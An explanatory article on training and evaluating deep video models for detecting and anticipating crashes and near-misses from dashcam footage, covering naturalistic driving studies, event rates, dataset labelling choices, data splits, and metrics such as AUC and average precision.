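# Training and testing deep video models on small labelled datasets of near-misses and crashes

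## Rare driving events and the video models trained on them

Deep video models for road safety are neural networks that take a second or two of footage from a vehicle's camera and score how likely it is to show, or lead up to, a crash or near-miss. They learn from labelled examples, which are scarce. The Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), a US study, fitted cameras and sensors to the cars of some 3,400 drivers between 2010 and 2013. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports that the study's analysts found 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-misses in about 5.5 million trip recordings. Few developers have close to that much footage. Most of the dashcam collections that *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) lists hold between 1,000 and 5,000 clips, and a group starting on its own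 may have a few hundred.

### Crashes, near-misses and ordinary driving

In SHRP 2, a crash is any contact between the ego-vehicle (the one carrying the camera) and another object, at any speed, that measurably transfers or dissipates energy. Accidentally running off the road also counts. A near-miss, which traffic researchers usually call a near-crash, is a situation in which somebody avoided a crash only by rapidly braking, steering or accelerating. Crashes and near-misses together make up the safety-critical events. Researchers also sample stretches of ordinary driving for comparison. Clips that contain the event are positives, and the rest are negatives.

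Near-misses are attractive as training examples because they are more frequent than crashes and can be filmed without anyone being hurt. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) reports that they occur roughly 10 to 15 times as often. Official records mostly omit them. Regulators tend to require reports only of crashes with injury or damage, according to *SAVeD* (2025), a dataset of social-media video from cars with driver assistance.

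Whether a near-miss can stand in for a crash depends on how similar the seconds before each are. Guo and colleagues compared 68 crashes with 760 near-misses from an earlier study of about 100 instrumented cars. The average number of contributing factors, such as drowsiness or an icy road, was nearly the same (2.04 for crashes, 2.14 for near-misses), and no factor appeared only in crashes. However, drivers reacted in 95% of the near-misses but only 66% of the crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-misses but only 5 of 14 crashes.

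This difference matters little for estimating risk factors, which was their purpose, but it may matter more for a video model. Hard braking changes what the camera records, and a network trained mainly on near-misses could end up scoring the evasive action instead of the danger that prompted it. Severity also limits how far near-misses can stand in for crashes. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), which rated 2,000 near-misses from SHRP 2, supports their use in modelling events of moderate and high severity and leaves extreme crashes to future research. Many developers merge the two classes. The 750 positives in the public Nexar set, for instance, are 400 collisions and 350 near-misses under one label.

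### Three tasks that share the same footage

*Classifying a finished clip* is the easiest of the tasks, because the model receives the whole event, including any impact or swerve. *ScVLM* (2024), a system that describes driving events in words, uses five-second clips from SHRP 2 with the event in the middle, and matches each with ordinary driving from earlier in the same trip. Such a classifier is useful to fleet operators and insurers because their cameras save a recording when the accelerometer registers a jolt, and many jolts are not crashes. For *VZCrash* (2026), a dataset built from such recordings, trained people reviewed every event with access to the video. A model that puts the most likely crashes first in the queue saves reviewers some of that work.

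*Detecting an event as it happens* means using only the frames recorded so far. Orlova, Kerssies and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying Traffic Anomaly Detection with Video Foundation Models*, slide a window of 16 frames, about a second and a half, along the video. The model scores each window and flags those above a threshold, typically 0.5. An accident may last only one or two seconds, according to Fang, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Based Traffic Accident Detection and Anticipation*, so nearly every window in a long recording shows no accident. Moura and colleagues instead use "detection" only for searching a complete recording afterwards.

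*Accident anticipation* means predicting a crash from video that ends before it happens. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) defines it as estimating, at each moment, the probability that the ego-vehicle will collide within a set time, based on the frames so far. The researchers asked ten people with defensive-driving certificates to mark when they would have acted, and the median over 726 events was 1.7 seconds before impact. The test clips in the Nexar challenge accordingly stop 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event.

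The obvious use for these models is to warn drivers. *VAGNet* (2026), which presents an anticipation model, adds two more: starting an avoidance manoeuvre and switching an automated vehicle into a defensive mode. Both kinds of error are dangerous, since a model that misses an impending crash does nothing to prevent it, and a false alarm may trigger sudden braking that creates a new risk. In *Observe Before You Alert*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) say a warning should come early enough to act on, be reliable enough to trust, and not interrupt the driver needlessly. Developers of automated vehicles also want near-miss footage for testing, because it captures the moments when a driver-assistance system comes close to failing. A model can search for such scenes in unlabelled recordings.

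A model's good result on finished clips is weak evidence that it can anticipate a crash, because the clips show the impact and the stopped cars afterwards. Results also depend on whether the test includes ordinary driving. In *Drive Video Analysis for the Detection of Traffic Near-Miss Incidents*, Kataoka, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) had a model sort near-miss clips from Japanese taxis into six classes by road user and level of risk. It scored 64.5%, against 68.4% for people. They then added a class for ordinary driving, which made up half of the test clips. People recognised it easily and their score rose to 78.7%, but the model had trouble with it and its score fell to 61.3%.

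### From frames to a score

A computer stores a video as a block of numbers. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (Zhou, 2026) uses 16 frames at eight per second, just under two seconds of video, and shrinks each to 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 16 × 224 × 224 × 3, or about 2.4 million numbers. Most video networks follow one of two designs, and both combine these numbers over many layers with weights, which are adjustable numbers set during training.

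A 3D convolutional network slides small filters over a block of video frames. A filter might cover three by three pixels in three successive frames, and its output is large wherever the video matches its pattern, such as an edge moving to the left. The next layer applies filters to those outputs, so later layers respond to larger and longer patterns, such as a car growing in the centre of the view. SlowFast, the network used in *Using SlowFast Networks for Near-Miss Incident Analysis in Dashcam Videos* (Zhang, Emura and Watanabe, 2024), runs two stacks of these layers side by side. One takes few frames to capture detail, and the other takes more frames to capture motion.

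A video transformer instead cuts the block of frames into pieces. In Zhou's model each piece covers two frames and 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 pieces, and the network turns each piece into a list of 768 numbers called a token. Twelve groups of layers then update the tokens. In each group, a step called attention compares every token with every other and mixes information between related tokens, so a pedestrian at the kerb can affect the representation of the lane ahead, however far apart they are in the frame. Convolution has a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels and frames belong together, but a transformer has to learn this from data, which is why, as Orlova and colleagues explain, its performance depends so heavily on earlier training with other video.

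The last step is much the same in both designs. The network averages its final features and computes two numbers from them, one for "event" and one for "no event". Suppose these are 2.0 and 0.5. The softmax function converts them to a probability of an event, e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.5) = 0.82.

Training compares that score with the label. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. For a score of 0.82, the penalty is −ln 0.82 = 0.20 if the clip was a near-miss and −ln 0.18 = 1.7 if it was ordinary driving. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty and goes on to the next batch of clips. One pass through all the training clips is an epoch, and training usually takes several, sometimes hundreds.

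### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide their labelled clips into three sets before training. They adjust the model's weights using only the training set. They use the validation set to make choices about the model, such as when to stop training and where to set the threshold. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the model performs on new events. Zhang and colleagues split 287 clips into 172 for training, 57 for validation and 58 for testing. Windows cut from the same clip must all go into the same set, or the test set will contain near-copies of the training material.

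A test set becomes less useful each time a developer looks at the results on it, because a developer who compares ten models on it and keeps the best has begun to fit the test set. To allow for this, Zhou divided the 1,500 Nexar videos into 316 for training, 110 for validation, 110 for a "seen" test set used in early comparisons, and 964 for the later analysis. The organisers of the Nexar challenge address the same problem by splitting their test set into a public half, used to rank entries during the competition, and a private half, used to decide the final order.

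These divisions are meant to expose overfitting, which occurs when a model learns peculiarities of its training clips that do not carry over to other events. Zhou's network has 86 million weights, about 270,000 for each training video, which is enough to memorise, for example, that the clip with the blue awning is a crash. Overfitting shows up as a gap between training error and test error. If a model errs on 2% of its training windows and 30% of its test windows, the gap is 28 percentage points, and only the test error indicates how well it will work in use. Typically both errors fall at first, then the training error keeps falling while the error on held-out clips levels off or rises. Goldshmidt and colleagues guard against this with early stopping, which ends training when results on the validation set no longer improve.

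### Measuring a model on ten clips

Suppose a test set holds four near-misses and six clips of ordinary driving, and a model ranks them like this:

| Rank | Score | Clip | Near-misses so far ÷ clips so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | near-miss | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | ordinary | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | near-miss | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.70 | near-miss | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.60 | ordinary | 3/5 = 0.60 |
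| 6 | 0.45 | ordinary | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.40 | near-miss | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.30 | ordinary | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.20 | ordinary | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.10 | ordinary | 4/10 = 0.40 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the model raises an alarm on the top five clips, three of them near-misses.

- **Recall** is the share of positives that the model catches: 3 of 4, or 0.75.
- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are right: 3 of 5, or 0.60.
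- **False-positive rate** is the share of negatives that set off an alarm: 2 of 6, or 0.33.

Moving the threshold changes all three. Two other measures need no threshold because they score the whole ranking. **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative. Random guessing gives 0.5. The four near-misses and six ordinary clips here form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. In rank order, the near-misses outrank 6, 5, 5 and 3 ordinary clips, so AUC is 19/24 = 0.79. **Average precision (AP)** is the average of the precision at each rank where a positive appears, which here is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75 + 0.57) / 4 = 0.75. A random ranking of a large test set has an AP about equal to the share of positives. In a set this small, a minor change in the ranking can shift AP a lot. Swapping the top two clips would lower it to 0.62.

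Precision and AP depend on the proportion of ordinary clips in the test set. Replacing each ordinary clip in the table with ten that have the same score leaves recall, false-positive rate and AUC unchanged, but lowers precision to 3/23, or 0.13, and AP to 0.38. In real driving, the proportion of ordinary clips is far higher still. Measuring a false-positive rate also requires negative clips, and Goldshmidt and colleagues note that DoTA and DADA-2000, two widely used accident datasets, contain none.

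A model that ranks events well can still be a poor alarm. In *Beyond the Beep* (2026), Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues report two versions of their collision model with nearly the same mean AP on the Nexar test (0.940 and 0.941), but one has a false-positive rate of 4.6% and the other 9.7%, which means about twice as many false alarms for the driver. Wang and colleagues compared six systems and found that the one with the highest AP averaged over lead times had the lowest precision at its working threshold. Anyone judging a model for use in a vehicle needs to know its threshold and its results at that threshold, as well as its AP or AUC.

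### The order of work

A developer with a fleet of cameras and no labels usually starts by estimating how many crashes and near-misses the fleet will record in the time available. The developer then labels the clips and chooses which ordinary driving to use as negatives. A model trained from scratch on those clips provides a baseline. Testing it on held-out events measures its performance, though the margin of error may be wide.

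If the model performs too poorly, the easiest remedy is generally to start from a network pretrained on other video and fine-tune it on the small dataset. The pretraining is often self-supervised, which requires no labels. The developer can then make more data by altering existing clips or simulating crashes, and after that collect more real events, which takes longest. The final test should use footage from other roads and cameras, because the training, validation and test sets from a single dataset share its quirks, and a model that relies on those quirks will still do well on that test set.

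## Estimating how many events a fleet will record

The expected number of events is the number of events per mile multiplied by the miles driven, so a developer who has not yet installed any cameras has to use a rate from someone who has. The best-documented rates come from two American studies. The older one, *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006), recorded 100 cars around Washington, DC, for about a year each. It found 82 crashes and 761 near-misses in roughly 2 million miles and 43,000 hours of driving, or about 41 crashes and 380 near-misses per million miles. Guo and colleagues took the crashes and near-misses they compared from this study.

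Published figures for the total distance driven in SHRP 2 differ. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* gives about 35 million vehicle miles, while the Federal Highway Administration's *SHRP2 Safety Fact Sheet* gives 49.5 million. The study recorded 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-misses, or 31 to 44 crashes and 55 to 77 near-misses per million miles, depending on which distance is right.

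The two studies report nearly the same crash rate, but their near-miss rates differ five- to sevenfold. Much of that gap probably comes from how thoroughly each team searched for them. Hankey and colleagues concentrated on crashes, reviewed the most extreme sensor readings first, and watched parts of only 6.7% of the trip recordings. They expect that many near-misses remain undetected, so the SHRP 2 near-miss rate is closer to a minimum for ordinary motorists. The 100-Car rate is probably high for ordinary motorists because Dingus and colleagues deliberately recruited extra young and high-mileage drivers in an area of heavy traffic.

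Taxi studies usually report events per vehicle instead of per mile. *Naturalistic Driving Database Development and Analysis of Crash and Near-Crash Traffic Events* (Pereira and Prevedouros, 2021) reports that 233 Honolulu taxis recorded 398 near-misses and 4 crashes between January and April 2020, when the pandemic ended the collection. It also cites a one-year study of 50 Beijing taxis that recorded 51 crashes and 3,010 near-misses. Kataoka and colleagues' Japanese collection came from more than 100 taxis between 2006 and 2015. Dividing each total by the study's vehicle-years (a vehicle-year is one vehicle on the road for one year) makes the results roughly comparable.

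| Collection | Vehicle-years | Near-misses | Near-misses per vehicle per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRP 2 cars | 4,300 | 2,705 | 0.6 |
| Japanese taxis | over 1,000 | 4,594 | under 5 |
| Honolulu taxis | up to 78 | 398 | 5 or more |
| 100-Car | about 104 | 761 | 7 |
| Beijing taxis | 50 | 3,010 | 60 |

The highest rate in the table is about a hundred times the lowest. Taxis cover more miles than private cars, and traffic differs between cities, but the teams also used different thresholds and definitions. A borrowed rate therefore gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and a short pilot with the developer's own cameras would give a better one.

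### A worked estimate for 200 cars

Suppose a fleet has 200 cars that each drive 12,000 miles a year, or 2.4 million miles in total. At the lower SHRP 2 rate it will have about 131 near-misses a year (2.4 × 54.6), and at the 100-Car rate about 913 (2.4 × 380.5). It will also have between 75 and 106 crashes a year. Most of the crashes will be trivial. Of the 1,541 SHRP 2 crashes that Hankey and colleagues list by severity, 637 were low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb on a tight turn, and only 271 were serious enough that the police would probably have wanted a report. At that proportion, the fleet will have 13 to 19 serious crashes a year.

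Some kinds of event are much more common than others. Dingus and colleagues sorted their near-misses by what the car nearly hit or what nearly hit it, and the table applies their proportions to the fleet.

| Conflict with | Near-misses in 100-Car | Fleet of 200, low rate | Fleet of 200, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 380 | 65 | 456 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 115 | 20 | 138 |
| Vehicle behind | 70 | 12 | 84 |
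| Animal | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Pedestrian | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Cyclist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All kinds, including others | 761 | 131 | 913 |

Half the near-misses involve the vehicle ahead. The 9% that involve a vehicle behind are of little use to a developer with only a forward-facing camera. The fleet could have near-misses with cyclists even though the sample contains none. If cyclists were involved in 0.4% of all near-misses, a sample of 761 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.996^761 ≈ 0.05), so the data are compatible with three or four near-misses with cyclists a year at the high rate.

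Location matters as much as fleet size. In the Japanese taxi collection, 63% of the 4,594 near-misses involved cyclists (1,546) or pedestrians (1,334), though the annotators' choice of clips may also have affected the mix. A developer who needs those events would do better with a few dozen taxis in a Japanese city than with hundreds of commuters in Virginia.

### From the road to the training set

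These figures count only the events that somebody found. An event can be lost at several stages before it becomes a usable clip. The first is the trigger, the rule that determines when a recorder saves footage or where an analyst looks. The Japanese taxis saved 15 seconds of video whenever braking exceeded 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity, which slows a car by about 18 km/h every second. SHRP 2 recorded whole trips and applied about a dozen triggers to the sensor data afterwards. These included braking of at least 0.65 g, sideways acceleration of at least 0.75 g lasting 0.2 seconds, and a swerve, in which the car turns sharply one way and then the other within two seconds.

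Most of the recordings these rules produce are *false triggers*. In SHRP 2, hard braking was the most accurate trigger, but reviewers confirmed only 22% of its hits. About half of those were milder conflicts that the study did not keep, so roughly 11% of all hits were crashes or near-misses. The confirmed share was 4% for anti-lock braking, 2% for sideways acceleration, and under 1% for swerves. Potholes and speed bumps also cause false triggers. MLIT's *映像記録型ドライブレコーダ活用モデル事業 調査報告書* (2009), a Japanese transport ministry report on dashcams in commercial fleets, lists driving over bumps among the unwanted recordings that operators have to weed out. In Honolulu, the researchers could see no near-miss in 237 of 444 clips from the test phase and 131 of 533 from the main phase.

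Better filters can increase the share of recorded events that are near-misses. NILIM, a Japanese government institute that studies roads, reports that simple rules based on the shape of the speed and acceleration curves raised that share to more than 80%. But that figure doesn't measure how many real near-misses the rules discarded. Dingus and colleagues tried to define a near-miss from sensor readings alone and concluded that this was not feasible, because the readings were virtually identical to those from many ordinary situations. Braking hard for a red light, for example, produces much the same curve as braking hard for a child.

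*Events with no trigger* are harder to count, since nobody sees them. Sometimes another road user takes the evasive action. If a pedestrian jumps back onto the kerb while the ego-vehicle carries on at a steady speed, its accelerometer registers nothing unusual. The same is true when nobody reacts and the two miss each other. Crashes are easier to find because the impact often exceeds 1 g, although a gentle bump in a car park may not. Lowering the threshold recovers some of the missing events but also causes many more false triggers. Dingus and colleagues thought a larger study might reasonably settle for about 70% of near-misses if false alarms could be held to around 10%.

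A braking trigger also determines which events enter the training data. Every near-miss it records includes hard braking, so a model trained on these recordings cannot learn what a near-miss looks like when the driver fails to notice it. The recordings also contain little ordinary driving. In *Pedestrian Near-Miss Analysis on Vehicle-Mounted Driving Recorders*, Suzuki, Aoki and Kataoka (2017) trained a network on pedestrian near-misses recorded by taxis with the same 0.5 g trigger. They had 1,516 videos but few frames without a pedestrian, and the network was poor at recognising an empty road as safe, which they attributed to overfitting.

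*Human review* is slow but feasible. In the 100-Car study, a trained reviewer could sort about 50 triggers an hour into real conflicts and false triggers. The confirmed share in SHRP 2 implies that its hard-braking trigger fired about 42,000 times. Sorting these at the same speed would take 840 hours, or 210 working days for one person under SHRP 2's limit of four hours of review a day. Describing and labelling the events in detail would take additional time.

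*Equipment problems and missing consent* remove more events. Of the 82 crashes in the 100-Car study, 13 lacked complete data, some because a camera or sensor failed and others because they happened during the 90 seconds the computer took to start. In SHRP 2, staff checked who was driving in nearly 6.5 million trip files and excluded 15% of them. In most of the excluded files, the driver had probably never signed a consent form, such as a friend borrowing the car.

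The Japanese taxi collection shows the combined effect. A decade of recording produced more than 60,000 videos, of which just over 5,000 were near-misses. Kataoka and colleagues left out events where a collision was between 0.5 and 2 seconds away, to keep a clear visual difference between high and low risk. Checking and corrections brought the total to 4,594. Of these, 1,676 were high-risk, and 388 of those involved pedestrians. After the researchers set aside 50 for testing, 338 high-risk pedestrian near-misses remained for training, or about one for every three years a taxi spent on the road.

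### Footage that exists but is out of reach

Even those 338 clips are available only to the institute that holds them, because Kataoka and colleagues kept the database private for copyright reasons. Most developers therefore have access to less near-miss footage than exists.

The clearest case is the archive at the Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology. According to the university's *What is the Near-Miss Database?*, it took over the archive from Japan's Society of Automotive Engineers in 2010, and an association of car companies and related organisations supports the archive through membership. *Drive Recorder Database for Accident/Incident Study* (Raksincharoensak, 2013) describes about 215 vehicles in Tokyo and four other areas. By then, the vehicles with one camera had supplied about 50,500 events: 35,000 of low severity, 12,000 medium, 3,200 high, and 320 accidents.

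The archive has since grown to more than 220,000 clips, but Gan, Dao and Zettsu (2025) used only 1,000 of them in *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making*, citing copyright constraints. They took about 143 clips of each of seven kinds of conflict. If the proportions from 2013 still hold, the full archive contains around 15,000 high-severity near-misses and accidents, several times as many as SHRP 2 found in 4,300 vehicle-years.

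Privacy also restricts access. SHRP 2 filmed drivers' faces, and a trip that starts at someone's home can identify them even without the face. The programme's guide, SHRP2 (2014), says only qualified researchers can see certain data. Taxi and delivery companies own much of the remaining footage, and NILIM notes that road authorities need their cooperation to use it. A developer with a modest budget may get more events by negotiating access to an existing archive than from a year of driving.

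### The curse of rarity

More footage does not help in proportion to its length. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) defines the curse as events being so infrequent that most of the available data contain little information about them. This makes it harder both to measure how often the events occur and to train a model to recognise them.

Measurement is the simpler case. Suppose a developer examines n stretches of driving, each with the same small probability p of containing a near-miss, and finds k of them. The natural estimate of p is k/n. If the stretches are independent, k follows a binomial distribution with variance np(1−p), so the estimate k/n has variance p(1−p)/n. The relative error is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p itself:

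relative error = √(p(1−p)/n) / p = √((1−p)/(np))

When p is small, 1−p is almost 1 and the formula reduces to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of events. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 events, whether they occur once in a thousand stretches or once in a million. Finding that many takes about 100,000 stretches of footage in the first case and 100 million in the second. Halving the error to 5% requires 400 events.

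This is one standard error, so the usual 95% margin after 100 events is about ±20%. A pilot of 20 taxis for one month, at five near-misses per taxi per year, would yield about eight events and a standard error of 35%. The real uncertainty is often larger, because events are not independent. In the 100-Car study, one driver in six had no near-misses, while about three drivers had between 25 and 50 each, together 10 to 20% of the total. An estimate from a small fleet that happens to include one such driver will be far too high.

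The same imbalance affects training. If each of the 761 near-misses in the 100-Car study filled three two-second windows, about one window in 34,000 contained a near-miss. At that frequency, only about one in 530 training batches of 64 windows would include a near-miss.

Liu and Feng show how the rarity of events affects the gradient, the set of slopes that the training algorithm uses to adjust each weight. Let X be the gradient from one sample, μ its average, and ρ the share of samples that contain a rare event. They assume that the gradients from ordinary samples average out to zero, so all the useful signal comes from the rare ones. Setting every ordinary sample's gradient to zero then leaves the average at μ but removes much of the noise. If gradients from rare and ordinary samples are similar in size, the variance per sample falls from E[X²] − μ² to ρE[X²] − μ², a reduction by a factor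 of at least 1/ρ. With ρ at 1 in 34,000, training that keeps the ordinary samples' gradients would need at least 34,000 times as many samples to estimate the average gradient equally well.

The zero-average assumption is too strong for a model that has to raise alarms, because the model learns what to ignore from ordinary driving. But most ordinary windows stop being informative early in training. Once the model gives an empty road a score of 0.001, the cross-entropy penalty is only 0.001, compared with 6.9 for a near-miss with the same score. The many tiny penalties still add up to push scores down. A model can balance them against the few large penalties from near-misses by giving every window a score of about 1 in 34,000, in which case it has learned how rare near-misses are but not what they look like.

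Ordinary windows are useful for training only when they resemble danger, such as a hard stop at a traffic light. Not every second of a crash clip is useful either, because, as Liu and Feng point out, the early part may contain no danger. They also say the rare set should include near-misses as well as crashes, so that a driving system learns from successful escapes as well as failures. They see deciding which samples belong in the set as the main difficulty.

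*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which deals with imbalances above 10,000 to 1, warns that simple corrections have drawbacks, since repeating positive examples encourages overfitting and discarding negative ones loses information. Its experiments used a simulated moon lander and a walking robot, so they show little about road video.

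### Small counts within a large total

Several hundred near-misses may include only a few of some types. By the formula above, the 100-Car study measured its overall near-miss rate to within about 4%, but the error is 32% for near-misses with animals, of which there were 10, and 41% for those with pedestrians, of which there were 6. At three pedestrian near-misses per million miles, collecting 100 would take about 33 million miles, roughly the whole of SHRP 2 by the lower estimate of its mileage. Zhang and colleagues had 287 clips. Even if every clip showed a near-miss, a set of that size would contain two or three pedestrian near-misses at the 100-Car proportions.

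Splitting the events by condition leaves even fewer of each kind. Of the 402 events in Honolulu, 24% had pedestrians present, 10% happened on wet roads and 16% happened in the dark. If these conditions were independent, about ten events would have both pedestrians and a wet road. Only one or two of those would also be in the dark, which is too few to train on and far too few to test with.

Fog is rarer still in most places. If 1% of the 200-car fleet's driving is in fog, and fog does not change the risk, the fleet would record between one and nine near-misses in fog each year. Even at the high rate, it would record one involving a pedestrian in fog only about every 14 years.

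## Defining the event, labelling it and choosing the negatives

Before training on a few hundred clips, a developer has to decide what counts as a near-miss, whose danger to include, when the danger begins and which clips to use as negatives. The teams behind the public datasets made these decisions differently, and a model trained on one dataset reflects that team's choices.

Five datasets recur in the research. *Anticipating Accidents in Dashcam Videos* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced DAD, which consists of five-second clips. *Uncertainty-based Traffic Accident Anticipation with Spatio-Temporal Relational Learning* (Bao, Yu and Kong, 2020) introduced CCD, and *When, Where, and What?* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced DoTA. The other two are DADA-2000 and the public dataset from Nexar, a dashcam company.

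| Set | Positives | Negatives | Source | Positives that involve the ego-vehicle | What marks the start of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 620 | 1,130 | Dashcams in six Taiwanese cities | 8% | The crash, in the last half-second of the clip |
| CCD | 1,500 | 3,000 | Crashes from YouTube, ordinary driving from BDD100K | Labelled for each clip | The crash |
| DADA-2000 | about 2,000 | 0 | Crash videos from highways, towns, country roads and tunnels | 60% | The other road user is half in view |
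| DoTA | 4,677 | 0 | YouTube videos from several countries | 56% | The accident becomes inevitable |
| Nexar | 750 | 750 | Nexar dashcams in the US | 100% | A driver should act |

Nexar is the only one of the five designed to include near-misses. Its cameras save a recording after hard braking or sudden acceleration, and annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of these recordings. From those that passed the annotators' checks, Moura and colleagues randomly selected 400 collisions, 350 near-misses and 750 videos of ordinary driving. Most videos last about 40 seconds. Every positive involves another car or truck and an actual or potential impact to the front of the ego-vehicle. A model trained only on this set therefore has no examples of near-misses with pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or animals to learn from.

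The number of clips can overstate the number of events. Nexar's separate test set has 1,344 clips cut from 568 recordings, with up to three clips from the same event. *VAGNet* lists 1,422 Nexar positives because it adds the 672 positive test clips to the 750 positive training videos. *STAGNet* (Vipulananthan, Mohottala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on another anticipation model, reports that DAD's 1,750 clips come from 678 videos.

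### What counts as a near-miss

Most definitions of a near-miss require an evasive action, but they differ on whose action counts. SHRP 2 accepts one by anybody involved. *VZCrash* cites the SHRP 2 definition but requires the ego-vehicle to make the manoeuvre, which excludes events where a cyclist swerves away from an ego-vehicle that never brakes. Nexar's annotators looked for a "close call" between the ego-vehicle and another party, which leaves more to their judgement.

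A measurable rule reduces the need for judgement. *A Benchmark for Cycling Close Pass Near Miss Event Detection* (Li, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) uses the legal passing distance in the Australian state of Victoria. A pass counts as a near-miss if the vehicle comes closer to the cyclist than 1 metre, or 1.5 metres where the speed limit is above 60 km/h. This rule makes labels reproducible, and a simulator can apply it automatically because every distance is available. However, it gives odd results near the threshold. On a 50 km/h street, a slow, steady pass at 0.9 metres is a near-miss, but a fast one at 1.1 metres that forces the rider into the kerb is not.

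The size of the positive class depends on where annotators draw the line between near-misses and milder events. *AUTOPILOT VQA* (2026), a test of how well AI models answer questions about dashcam video, covers more than 600 clips. About 11% are near-misses, and another 17% show a hazard that the driver avoided in advance. Counting both as near-misses would raise their number from about 66 to about 168. In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt and colleagues labelled hard braking separately and counted 34,900 such events, compared with 24,100 positives. If they had counted all hard braking as near-misses, it would have made up most of the positive class.

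Whether crashes and near-misses should share a label depends on the model's purpose. Moura and colleagues count both as positives because they want a model that warns of danger. *VZCrash* labels near-misses as negatives, along with potholes and trailer docking, because it is meant for recognising actual crashes from motion-sensor readings. Merging the two datasets without relabelling would train a model on contradictory labels for near-misses.

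The choice also changes the amount of training data. *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026), which trains a model that handles both video and text, cuts about 10,000 Nexar videos into chunks of four to six seconds, producing 1,000 collision chunks, 9,000 near-miss chunks and 43,000 chunks of normal driving. Counting near-misses as positives along with collisions gives ten times as many positive chunks as using collisions alone. Having annotators record crashes, near-misses and hard braking separately is safest, because a developer can merge labels in seconds but has to watch the videos again to split them.

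### Whose danger it is

A dashcam also films crashes between other vehicles. In 2025, Goldshmidt and colleagues at Nexar reviewed accidents in three older datasets and recorded whether each involved the ego-vehicle. The ego-vehicle was not involved in 150 of 163 accidents in DAD (92%), 255 of 582 in DoTA (43.8%) and 51 of 126 in DADA-2000 (40.5%). The counts exclude a few videos in which the crash came within two seconds of the start. Nexar has a commercial interest in showing that rival datasets are unsuitable, but it has published the labels so others can check them. Vipulananthan and colleagues also put the share of DAD accidents involving the ego-vehicle below 10%.

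When the ego-vehicle is about to hit something, the object usually grows in the camera's view, whereas two other vehicles about to collide converge on each other, often at a distance and off to one side. The ego-vehicle may even be standing still. A model trained mostly on crashes between other vehicles learns to detect visible accidents, so it may raise the same alarm for a collision two lanes away as for a car braking directly ahead.

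Goldshmidt and colleagues tested two older anticipation models on accidents involving the ego-vehicle: UString, which Bao and colleagues introduced with CCD, and DSTA. On the Nexar test set, where half the clips are positive, the models had AUCs of 0.48 and 0.54, close to chance. On DoTA, their AUCs were only 0.54 and 0.55. Their APs there were 0.90 and 0.92, but 327 of the 367 test clips were positive, so a random ranking would have an AP of about 0.89. Nexar's own model, trained on its 1,500 public videos, had an AUC of 0.88 on Nexar and 0.70 on DoTA.

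This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because Nexar's model also uses a newer network and was trained on footage from the same kind of camera as the Nexar test. A cleaner experiment would train the same network on two sets of footage that differ only in whether they include crashes between other vehicles. The revised tests also omit those crashes instead of using them as negatives, so they can't measure how often a model gives a false alarm on them, which was the reason for separating them.

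A combined score can hide how differently a model performs on accidents that involve the ego-vehicle and those that don't. Orlova and colleagues trained a small video transformer on DoTA and tested it on DADA-2000. Its AUC was 0.90 for accidents involving the ego-vehicle, 0.78 for the others and 0.84 overall. The same model could therefore score quite differently on two test sets that contain different proportions of each type.

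Labels for other people's crashes are still useful for searching an archive for accidents and for reporting crashes to road authorities, since both tasks need to cover every crash. An automated vehicle also needs to recognise a pile-up ahead in time to avoid it. For a driver-warning model, a developer can keep these clips under a separate label and either leave them out of training or use those that posed no danger to the driver as negatives.

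### When the danger begins

An anticipation model also needs labels for which part of a positive clip to treat as dangerous. Suppose a van is waiting in a side road. It comes half into view six seconds before impact and starts to pull out two seconds before, and the driver can no longer avoid it 0.8 seconds before. The event starts six seconds before impact under the DADA-2000 definition, 0.8 seconds before in DoTA, and at the impact in CCD. In Nexar it probably starts a little under two seconds before impact, once an attentive driver would have noticed the van moving.

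Each definition has a drawback. Yao and colleagues argue that the DADA-2000 rule can start the event too early, because road users are often in view for some time before they do anything abnormal, and that marking only the crash doesn't support early detection. Their own rule relies on judgement, and a model that responds only once a crash is literally inevitable can no longer prevent it. Published descriptions of the same dataset may also conflict. Yao and colleagues say DAD marks the crash itself, while Goldshmidt and colleagues say it marks the start of abnormal behaviour. A developer using an older dataset should watch a few dozen clips with the labels displayed before relying on its published description.

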